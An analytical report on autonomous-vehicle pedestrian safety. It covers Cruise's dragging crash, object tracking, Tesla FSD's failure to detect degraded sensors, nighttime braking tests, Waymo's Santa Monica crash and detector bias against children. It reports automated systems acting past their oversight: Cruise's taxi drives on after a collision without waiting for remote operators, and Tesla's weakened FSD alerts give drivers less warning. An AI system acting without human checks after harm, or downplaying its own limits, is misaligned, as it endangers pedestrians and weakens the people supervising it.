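Cruise wrote on its blog that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But by Exponent's own figure, the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Exponent's argument that a human driver could not have stopped in time is more convincing. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed at least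 another 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop, so even one who began to react when the Nissan hit her would have run out of time. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, sometimes judging the software as a fast machine and sometimes as a human driver. The standard matters because the industry's case for safety rests partly on machines reacting faster than people.

Koopman also argues that the taxi was going too fast before anyone hit her. It accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The law also permits "any other action" that safeguards the pedestrian, so the breach is arguable. Whether or not it broke the law, the taxi could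 have stopped before reaching her if it had stayed at 13.5 mph, because a car at that speed needs only 4.8 metres to stop under the assumptions above.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on where the impact occurred. It located the impact using the object track from just before the collision. By then, according to Exponent, the taxi's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

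The accounts differ on her position at that moment. Exponent, working from the video, describes her landing face down on the road before the bumper hit her. Based on notes of what a remote operator saw, Koopman believes she was at least partly on the taxi's hood first. Exponent's version fits the lidar finding better, since a car's bodywork can easily hide someone lying low and close to it.

After a side impact, the software was meant to move the taxi to the outermost lane and stop there. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. Exponent calls the software's error about the impact location the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. The taxi started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

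This second failure occurred because the software lacked her position, not because it had failed to classify her. The software responded to a collision with an unclassified object exactly as it did to one with a pedestrian, so even a perfect classifier would not have kept the taxi still.

The taxi had other evidence that something was wrong. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated because her body was resisting the taxi's movement. The taxi stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet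 (30 metres). Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### Was the crash too unlikely to plan for?

According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian through the first collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The day after the crash, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of people beneath the cars. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding it.

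Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Without having to predict where the person will land, designers can make a self-driving car slow down when a nearby collision looks likely, which gives it more time to respond. He also argues that software should allow for the possibility that people it has stopped tracking are still there, especially someone another car has just hit a few feet away.

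Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. This is rare for a single car, but a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would average between one such collision every two years and five a year. Koopman points out that road deaths are themselves so infrequent that they are usually measured per 100 million miles. A developer that dismisses events this rare could therefore overlook many of the ways its cars might kill someone.

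Cruise's position is stronger for the seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Pedestrians and cars often come close to each other in a city, and a taxi that slowed for every possible collision between them would keep braking unnecessarily. That argument is much weaker after the first collision, because actual collisions nearby are uncommon, and weaker still once the taxi has hit something itself and stopped.

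The taxi contacted Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds, but it did not wait for them before moving. Koopman suggests that public complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced this design, although neither investigation confirms it. Smith worries that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become shorthand for the crash, because it leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled. That driver caused the first collision but had no part in the taxi's decision to move again.

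### How long to assume that a vanished person is still there

When detections of an object stop, a tracker cannot immediately determine whether the object has left, is hidden, or was never there. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that trackers typically deleted a track after fewer than five missed frames, or less than half a second at ten frames a second. In a standard test, one leading tracker gave vehicles a new identity 2,891 times, in all but one case because it had deleted the old track too soon.

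One 2021 tracker never deletes a track, so an object that reappears near the Kalman filter's forecast keeps its old identity. This reduced identity changes for vehicles to 114. *SimpleTrack*, another tracker from 2021, cut premature deletions of pedestrian tracks by 70%, but its paper still attributes 72% of the remaining identity changes to premature deletion.

Tracking a pedestrian can help protect them only if the planner receives the track. Wang and colleagues' tracker outputs an object only in frames where it has a matching detection, so that forecasts of hidden objects do not count as false alarms. The tracker could therefore keep following a hidden pedestrian internally while the planner treated the road as clear.

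Object permanence is the principle that objects continue to exist when nobody can sense them. *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who disappears behind a pole. A detector that examines each frame separately no longer detects the person, so the car may choose a path that leads to a collision when the person reappears. The paper's detector uses earlier detections to guide its search, and it kept detecting a pedestrian who was mostly hidden for 30 frames.

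Standard tests can penalise a driving system for keeping track of a pedestrian it can't currently see. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of the road users and other objects in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, are completely unobservable at any given moment. The usual scoring leaves these objects out, so it counts a correct prediction of a hidden pedestrian as a false alarm. Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions, mostly by interpolating between sightings. They then built a driving model that carries each object forward from the previous frame without using the new image, and combines the result with what the cameras currently show.

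On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.249 on hidden objects and 0.421 on visible ones. SparseDrive, the model it extends, scored zero on hidden objects. The improvement required both new training data and a new design. The new components still scored zero when Papais and colleagues trained them on the standard labels, and SparseDrive scored only 0.021 when trained on the new labels. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came near the car's planned path, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. The test used recorded traffic, so it does not show how other road users would have responded.

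These methods might not have located the woman in San Francisco. They forecast hidden movement from earlier movement, and the BeyondSight test excludes sudden changes that cannot be inferred from surrounding observations. If the Nissan held its speed, it carried her about 17 metres along the road in 1.7 seconds. A forecast based on her walking pace would have placed her near the crosswalk.

A system can allow for this by storing an area instead of a single position. After t seconds, someone moving at speed v could be anywhere within a distance vt of where they were last detected. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the radius is 1.4 metres after one second and 14 metres after ten. A car that avoided the whole area would soon be unable to move, but it can exclude any part that its sensors show to be empty. The remaining area might be behind a van or underneath the car itself.

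The right time limit therefore depends on what the sensors can rule out and how much harm a wrong guess would do. In moving traffic, a car that keeps too many outdated tracks will brake for people who have gone, and Papais and colleagues list such false persistence among their model's limitations. After a collision, the car is already stationary and can request a check by a remote operator. Waiting was justified for Cruise's taxi even without an accurate track, because it had tracked a pedestrian nearby seconds earlier, had just hit something, and could not see beneath itself with lidar.

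### People against or underneath the car

A sensor under the vehicle could help to confirm that nobody is there, but Koopman argues that Cruise's taxi could have avoided dragging the woman even without such a sensor, because its side camera showed her legs. He infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs protruding from under a car. Normal driving provides almost no such images, so developers would need to stage or simulate them.

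Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless software systems in November 2023 to update the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. The remedy Cruise described addressed the dragging but not the loss of the pedestrian's track before the first impact. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal safety investigation, records that Cruise had ceased business operations.

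A related failure occurred in San Francisco on 8 May 2025, when someone on an electric scooter hit a stopped, empty robotaxi belonging to another company, Zoox. The rider fell beside the vehicle, which then started to move but did not touch them. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting a person lying at certain points immediately beside the vehicle when it was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles but did not describe the change in detail. It considered the risk absent at higher speeds, partly because tracking was highly unlikely to fail while the vehicle was moving and partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. An impact detector cannot protect someone who falls beside a stationary car without touching it, so their safety still depends on the car continuing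 to detect them or store their position.

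## When the sensors cannot see the person: glare, darkness and parked cars

In San Francisco, the taxi tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before its software lost track of her. In other crashes, the sensors never capture usable data about the person. Glare, fog, dust or darkness may impair the sensor, or a parked van may hide the person from a sensor that is working well.

The software can calculate which parts of the road a parked van hides and slow the car accordingly. But when glare or darkness impairs a camera, it still delivers images, and a washed-out image with no detections can pass for an empty road. The software therefore needs degradation detection, a function meant to detect when the sensors can no longer see well enough. If that fails too, the car may carry on at full speed.

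### Tesla's missing alerts

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it, so it counts as driver assistance, not an ADS. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection at the same time.

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026 the agency was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect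 common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A pedestrian is a smaller target than a vehicle, so conditions that hide a car from the cameras will usually hide a person too.

A late alert helps little because even an attentive driver needs about a second to react. A driver who has come to trust the system will probably take longer, as the Tempe operator's behaviour suggests.

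Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which vehicles.

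The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also gives no crash rate per mile. Its findings are strong evidence that degradation detection failed in particular crashes, but they don't show how often it fails or how FSD compares with human drivers, who also crash in fog and glare.

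Tesla's public statements are far more confident. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if this works for glare, it would not necessarily help with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Tesla has also posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", although it states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise the system. When the investigation escalated, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics.

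NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can provide the basis for seeking a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency planned to analyse six more recent incidents. The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Removing the chime makes the alert easier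 to miss, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers.

The letter also asks for the degradation detector's false-alarm rate, miss rate and trigger threshold. Developers face the same trade-off as with pedestrian detection. If the function triggers whenever the sun is low, drivers will learn to ignore it, but a stricter threshold lets more real degradation go unreported. A safety case that relies on this kind of run-time monitor needs to give the monitor's miss rate separately for glare, fog and dust, because good performance in one may not carry over to the others.

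### Darkness and reflective clothing

NHTSA left ordinary darkness out of its definition of reduced visibility, reasoning that a car can overcome it with headlights. Track tests of automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver does not react to a hazard, show that headlights are often not enough. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to figures in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

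AAA, an American motoring organisation, tested four cars on a closed course at 25 mph (40 km/h). An adult dummy crossed at walking pace, timed so that the car would hit it unless the car slowed down. The test driver released the accelerator within half a second of any warning but never touched the brake. In the night tests, the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting. The dummy wore either its standard clothing or the kind of fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that road workers commonly wear. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

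| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

This is a large improvement on 2019, when older versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs without braking or giving a warning. But results still varied widely between cars. The Malibu did better when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, whereas the Accord gave no warning and hit the dummy in that clothing at full speed all five times. Five runs are also too few to show that a car is reliable. A car that hits the dummy one time in ten would still have a 59% chance of avoiding it in all five runs.

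The Tesla hit the dummy in standard clothing more often by day than at night, even though it evidently detected the dummy in daylight. In all five daytime runs the car gave a warning from at least 23 metres away but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only through regenerative braking, which began when the driver released the accelerator, and it hit the dummy twice at about 16 mph. In its discussion, AAA says regenerative braking was sufficient to avoid impact in these runs, which contradicts its own results. A tester who counted only collisions could have mistaken the daytime collisions for perception failures.

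An earlier experiment at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, supports the Accord's result. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing adult mannequin. They dressed it in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. They left the crosswalk unlit or lit it to 10 or 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

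With the mannequin in black and no lighting at the crosswalk, the CR-V did not slow at all on low beams but cut its speed by 40% on high beams, and the CX-5's speed reduction rose from 30% to 68%. Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but strips on the mannequin had the opposite effect on these two cars, and neither slowed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night, but their experiment could not separate the two explanations.

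These results refute a tester's natural assumption that a person in black is the hardest case and that anyone more visible is safer. They also show that a good score with one outfit may imply little about another. The CR-V had earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the IIHS's regular night test, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. In that test the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

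None of this applies directly to robotaxis with lidar, because lidar supplies its own light. Uber's lidar picked up Herzberg in the dark, and the system failed at a later stage. Reflective material might still cause problems for other sensors or for the detector, so a developer would need to test it on the actual system.

### The Santa Monica crash

A driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and neither glare nor darkness played a part. The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

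NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school's surveillance camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph. She came from its left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its front. Waymo describes her as emerging from behind a "tall SUV", and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) calls that SUV double-parked. The NTSB's description is more recent and specific.

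Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as evidence of a safety benefit.

Waymo's comparison seems fair as a measure of reaction. If the car and the modelled driver braked equally hard, at 7.72 m/s², the driver would have started only about 0.27 seconds after the car, so the modelled driver was not unusually slow. But the model covers only what happens after the child appears, and the main dispute is about how fast the car approached her.

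Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have avoided a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, asked Waymo to release the video so others could judge what the child was doing before she emerged.

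Waymo's figures allow a rough check of Koopman's argument. Braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. The braking that took Waymo's car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped a car travelling at

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph.

At 15 mph the car would have stopped just short of her if she had appeared the same distance ahead. If the car's reaction time was 0.4 seconds, the modelled human driver would have reacted later but still stopped in time from about 13 mph.

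This calculation relies on Waymo's approximate speeds, and the NTSB has so far confirmed only the 17 mph. A slower car would also have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. It might have been far enough back to stop easily, or she might have waited for it to pass.

A speed of 17 mph was legal at that spot, where the limit was 25 mph. But the crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit, which the car must have left less than two seconds earlier. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone or determined the probable cause of the crash. NHTSA is separately investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day, the nearby school, and the presence of other children and a crossing guard. It has since asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, and Waymo's reply reproduces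 those questions.

### Choosing a speed for people who might be there

Better detection cannot protect someone who is completely hidden. Roadside sensors could help where they exist, but otherwise the car has to slow down or leave more room beside the vehicles that might be hiding someone.

Suppose that a car is passing a line of stopped vehicles, with a gap of 1 metre between them and its side. Its main sensor is in the middle of the roof, 2 metres from the line. A child is standing between two of the vehicles, 1 metre beyond the corner of an SUV that blocks the view. When the sensor is 10 metres short of that corner, the line of sight past it reaches only

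1 × 2/10 = 0.2 metres

into the space where the child is. The sensor cannot register her until she is within 20 centimetres of the open road, so in practice the car first detects her as she comes out.

She then has to cross the gap, of width w, before she is in the car's path. At a speed p, this takes her w/p seconds. The car avoids hitting her if it can stop before it reaches her, or if it is already so close that it passes before she gets there. At higher speeds there are positions from which it can do neither. These disappear only if the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers while she crosses the gap:

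vt + v²/2a ≤ vw/p.

Solving for v gives the highest speed that meets this condition:

v = 2a(w/p − t).

The table uses the values for an automated emergency stop given earlier, a reaction time t of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration a of 7.72 m/s².

| Gap beside the stopped vehicles | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 36 mph | 9 mph |
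| 3 m | 60 mph | 21 mph |

With a 1-metre gap, a running child reaches the car's path in a third of a second, before the car has begun to brake. Driving more slowly then makes a collision less harmful but cannot rule it out. Moving over by a metre or two makes a very large difference, but there may not be space on a narrow street with oncoming traffic. The formula also does not cover people who run into the side of a passing car.

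A car that always obeyed these limits would crawl past every row of parked vehicles in a city, which would make it nearly useless and might provoke dangerous overtaking. Developers therefore have to judge how likely someone is to be hidden and about to run out. This is unlikely beside empty cars at midnight and much more likely beside a queue of parents dropping off children. Waymo's car was travelling 8 mph below the speed limit, so its software may have made some allowance for hidden pedestrians, but the company's account of the crash does not mention one.

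A speed rule helps a safety case because testers can check it without first establishing how often the detector misses hidden people. They can park a van, send out a dummy and see whether the car approaches slowly enough. It is harder to justify the assumptions behind the rule, such as how fast a child might run and how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a usable speed.

In fog, the car's speed must also match the distance at which the system can detect someone. If fog cuts that distance to 20 metres, the car can make the automated stop assumed above from up to 33 mph. If the car instead waits for its driver to notice the person and brake, the cautious assumptions used in road design allow only 13 mph. The system can apply either limit only if its degradation detection registers the fog in time.

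## Are some groups of people missed more often?

A car that can stop within the distance it can see protects everyone equally only if it detects everyone from the same distance. To check this, researchers sort the people in street photographs into groups and compare how often the detector misses each group. They have found a large and consistent gap between children and adults. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, and the most widely reported figure is absent from the revised version of the paper it came from.

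### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on 589 people in the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of urban photographs. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with the lowest miss rates. On average, the miss rate for children was 4 percentage points higher than the rate for adults, or about 1.3 times as high.

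This result is based on only about 41 children, 7% of the people, so a gap of 4 points corresponds to fewer than two children. Brandão reports that the gap is statistically significant, but the sample in that test is the methods, which all processed the same photographs. Because so many methods agree, the gap is unlikely to come from a quirk of one algorithm, but their agreement doesn't show whether these children were typical.

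*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, of eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images from vehicle-mounted cameras in Europe and the United States. Two annotators independently labelled the age group and gender of each person who was at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The table shows the average miss rate of the eight detectors for each group.

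| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The overall miss rate was 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Li and colleagues also compared the two groups for each detector on each of their four datasets. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

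The averages combine very different detectors. Cascade R-CNN, which can also detect vehicles and other objects, missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children. PRNet, which was designed specifically for pedestrians, missed 44.69% of adults and 61.25% of children. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people in both groups, but it missed children five times as often as adults, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. Brandão similarly found that the most accurate of the 33 methods missed children almost twice as often as adults.

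A developer who picks the most accurate detector may therefore leave children with a larger share of the remaining risk. This can still be the right choice, because a detector that misses more adults would make the shares more equal without making children any safer. Brandão's most accurate method detected more children than the runner-up did.

A safety case still needs a separate miss rate for children, because they have little effect on the overall rate. Children make up 3% of the people in Li and colleagues' data, and detecting every one of them would have lowered the overall miss rate by only 1.3 percentage points. A mathematical guarantee on the average miss rate would have the same weakness unless it also held for children separately.

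### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) used BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The study divided people into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns in the sun. Annotators disagreed about the skin type of people who appeared small, so the study kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set.

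Wilson and colleagues reported average precision, not miss rates. This score, from 0 to 100, falls when a detector misses people and also when it draws boxes that match nobody. The gap between skin tones depended on how closely a detector's box had to match the annotators' box. When the required overlap was 75%, eight detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

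Suppose a detector draws a box that is the right width but stops at a person's knees. The overlap is a little over 70%, so the box passes the usual test and fails the strict one. The car would still detect the person, although a system that estimates distance from where the feet meet the road would place them too far away. The 11-point gap therefore mostly reflects how accurately the detectors drew boxes around people they had found.

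Differences in labelling may have contributed to the gap. The eight detectors were trained on COCO, a general image collection whose boxes around people usually leave out umbrellas and suitcases, while BDD100K's boxes often include them. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the detectors on BDD100K, its gap on the strict test was 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the COCO version.

The sample was also too small to settle the question. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by as much as 17 points, which is more than the gap. All eight detectors scored lower for darker-skinned people on the strict test, but they were all run on the same 100 people.

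Li and colleagues measured miss rates by skin tone, but their result changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from 2023, the miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. In the later version, the gap for children is 20.14 points, but the skin-tone gap has reversed, and the miss rate is 0.44 points higher for light-skinned people.

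The later version's abstract and results section do not explain the change. Both versions report eight detectors, 8,311 images and 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change probably came from how the team ran or scored the detectors rather than from who appeared in the images. The later introduction still includes the claim that detectors show significant bias across skin-tone groups, but the same list of findings gives the skin-tone difference as 0.44%, which suggests that the claim is left over from the first version.

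The average of 0.44 points also hides differences between detectors. The four general detectors all missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of these differences were statistically significant. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those differences was significant. The revised results therefore do not support a general claim that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often. They also do not show that any particular detector detects both groups equally well.

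The two studies are less independent than they appear. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K. Their counts of 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people exactly match those Wilson and colleagues report for their training images. Both findings therefore depend on one dataset, and on people who appeared large enough in the images for annotators to judge their skin tone.

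Much of the press coverage is based on the first version. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* and Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* both give the 7.52% figure. Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* rounds it to 7.5% and adds that the systems were "20 percent better" at detecting adults than children. That wording confuses percentage points with relative differences. By the later figures, the detectors found 76% of adults and 56% of children, a difference of 20 percentage points, so they found adults 36% more often.

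The coverage also reached a public database of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), lists physical injury and death among the types of harm, although the study it describes tested detectors only on photographs.

In the earlier study, Wilson and colleagues found that one detector's precision was 2.8 points lower for darker-skinned people across all hours. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, whose work on 194,909 European pedestrians supplied the threshold figures given earlier, also misreport the study, citing it for 2.8% lower precision in low light. At night, the detector scored higher for darker-skinned people, 50.8 compared with 43.3, although only 15 of them appeared in the night images.

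### Darkness and rain

Li and colleagues' detectors performed worse at night for every group. The gap in miss rates between children and adults grew from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points, and Li and colleagues conclude that low light amplifies the bias. But the miss rate for adults doubled at night, so the relative gap narrowed. Detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night. The published percentages imply that only about 71 children appeared in the night images, too few to establish that the gap grew by 3 points.

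The difference in miss rate between men and women was negligible by day but 3.37 percentage points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Most of the night images came from a single dataset, EuroCity-Night, while the day images came from several, so differences in clothing or street lighting between the datasets could explain part of the change.

At night, the miss rate was 3.16 percentage points higher for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people, contrary to the common assumption that darker skin is harder to detect in the dark. But the percentages imply that the night images included only about 119 dark-skinned people, so chance could shift the gap by up to about 10 points in either direction, and either group could be at a disadvantage of several points. Clothing also covers most of a pedestrian's body, and in the mannequin tests described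 earlier, a change of clothing could determine whether a car slowed at all.

The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults was almost the same in dry weather (21.28 percentage points) and in rain (21.57). One version of the paper suggests that rain may reduce bias, because three detectors with a statistically significant gap in dry weather no longer had one in the rain. But every detector's miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain data included only about 20 children. With so few, even a large gap can fail to reach significance.

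### Posture, hidden legs and mobility aids

Age and skin tone are hard to label from a distance, but software can work out posture from the positions of a person's joints. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this for their pedestrians from 17 annotated points on each body, then compared how often eight detectors missed people in different postures. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average.

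People standing with their legs straight and close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with open legs or a bent knee. People with straight elbows had a rate 4.9 points higher than those with a bent elbow. The detectors' miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. The side view is especially important for safety because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

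Hidden legs had a larger effect, with the miss rate 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view. The increase was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. These figures do not isolate the effect of each joint, since someone whose ankle is hidden behind a parked car often has hidden knees as well. They still show that the detectors more often miss people visible only from the waist up, who are common on city streets.

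Disability has received less attention. Li and colleagues left it out because annotators can rarely identify it consistently in images from a vehicle. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced images labelled for vulnerable groups, including older people and people with disabilities. In a more detailed test, *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian.

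YOLOX, the detector with the best overall score, had an average precision of 72.2 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without a mobility aid and 8.8 for cane users. The detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without a mobility aid, which this test counts as an error, so the low score does not mean that YOLOX failed to detect them. On the road, that error would probably do less harm than a miss, although the car might overestimate how fast the person can walk.

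The high score for wheelchair users suggests that they are not hard to detect once the training images include them. It does not show how well a detector trained on ordinary street images would find them. Liu and colleagues note that widely used driving datasets, including Waymo's and nuScenes, do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. The study's conditions were also favourable. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, the training and test images came from the same car park on the same day, and the volunteers were students who did not normally use mobility aids.

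Tracking was less reliable than detection. In one test video, the best combination of detector and tracker created 451 tracks where the annotators had marked 35. A car that keeps starting new tracks for the same person may lose the history it needs to predict their movement, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

### Why detectors miss children

Size is the most obvious explanation. A person's height in an image is

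h = fH/Z,

where H is their actual height, Z their distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres therefore appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children tended to be smaller than those around adults, and that the boxes around missed people tended to be smaller than those around detected people.

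This is consistent with children being missed more often because they appear smaller in the image, but it doesn't prove it. A direct test would compare children with more distant adults of the same height in the image. If the gap disappeared, size would explain it. Brandão tried to reduce the effect of size by using only people fairly near the camera, but a child still appears smaller than an adult at the same distance.

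Training data could also matter, because a detector trained on few images of children may be worse at recognising them. To check whether the imbalance between adults and children in the test data affected their result, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults. The gap remained, so the imbalance did not cause it. This check does not show whether more children in the training data would help, because the detectors had already been trained.

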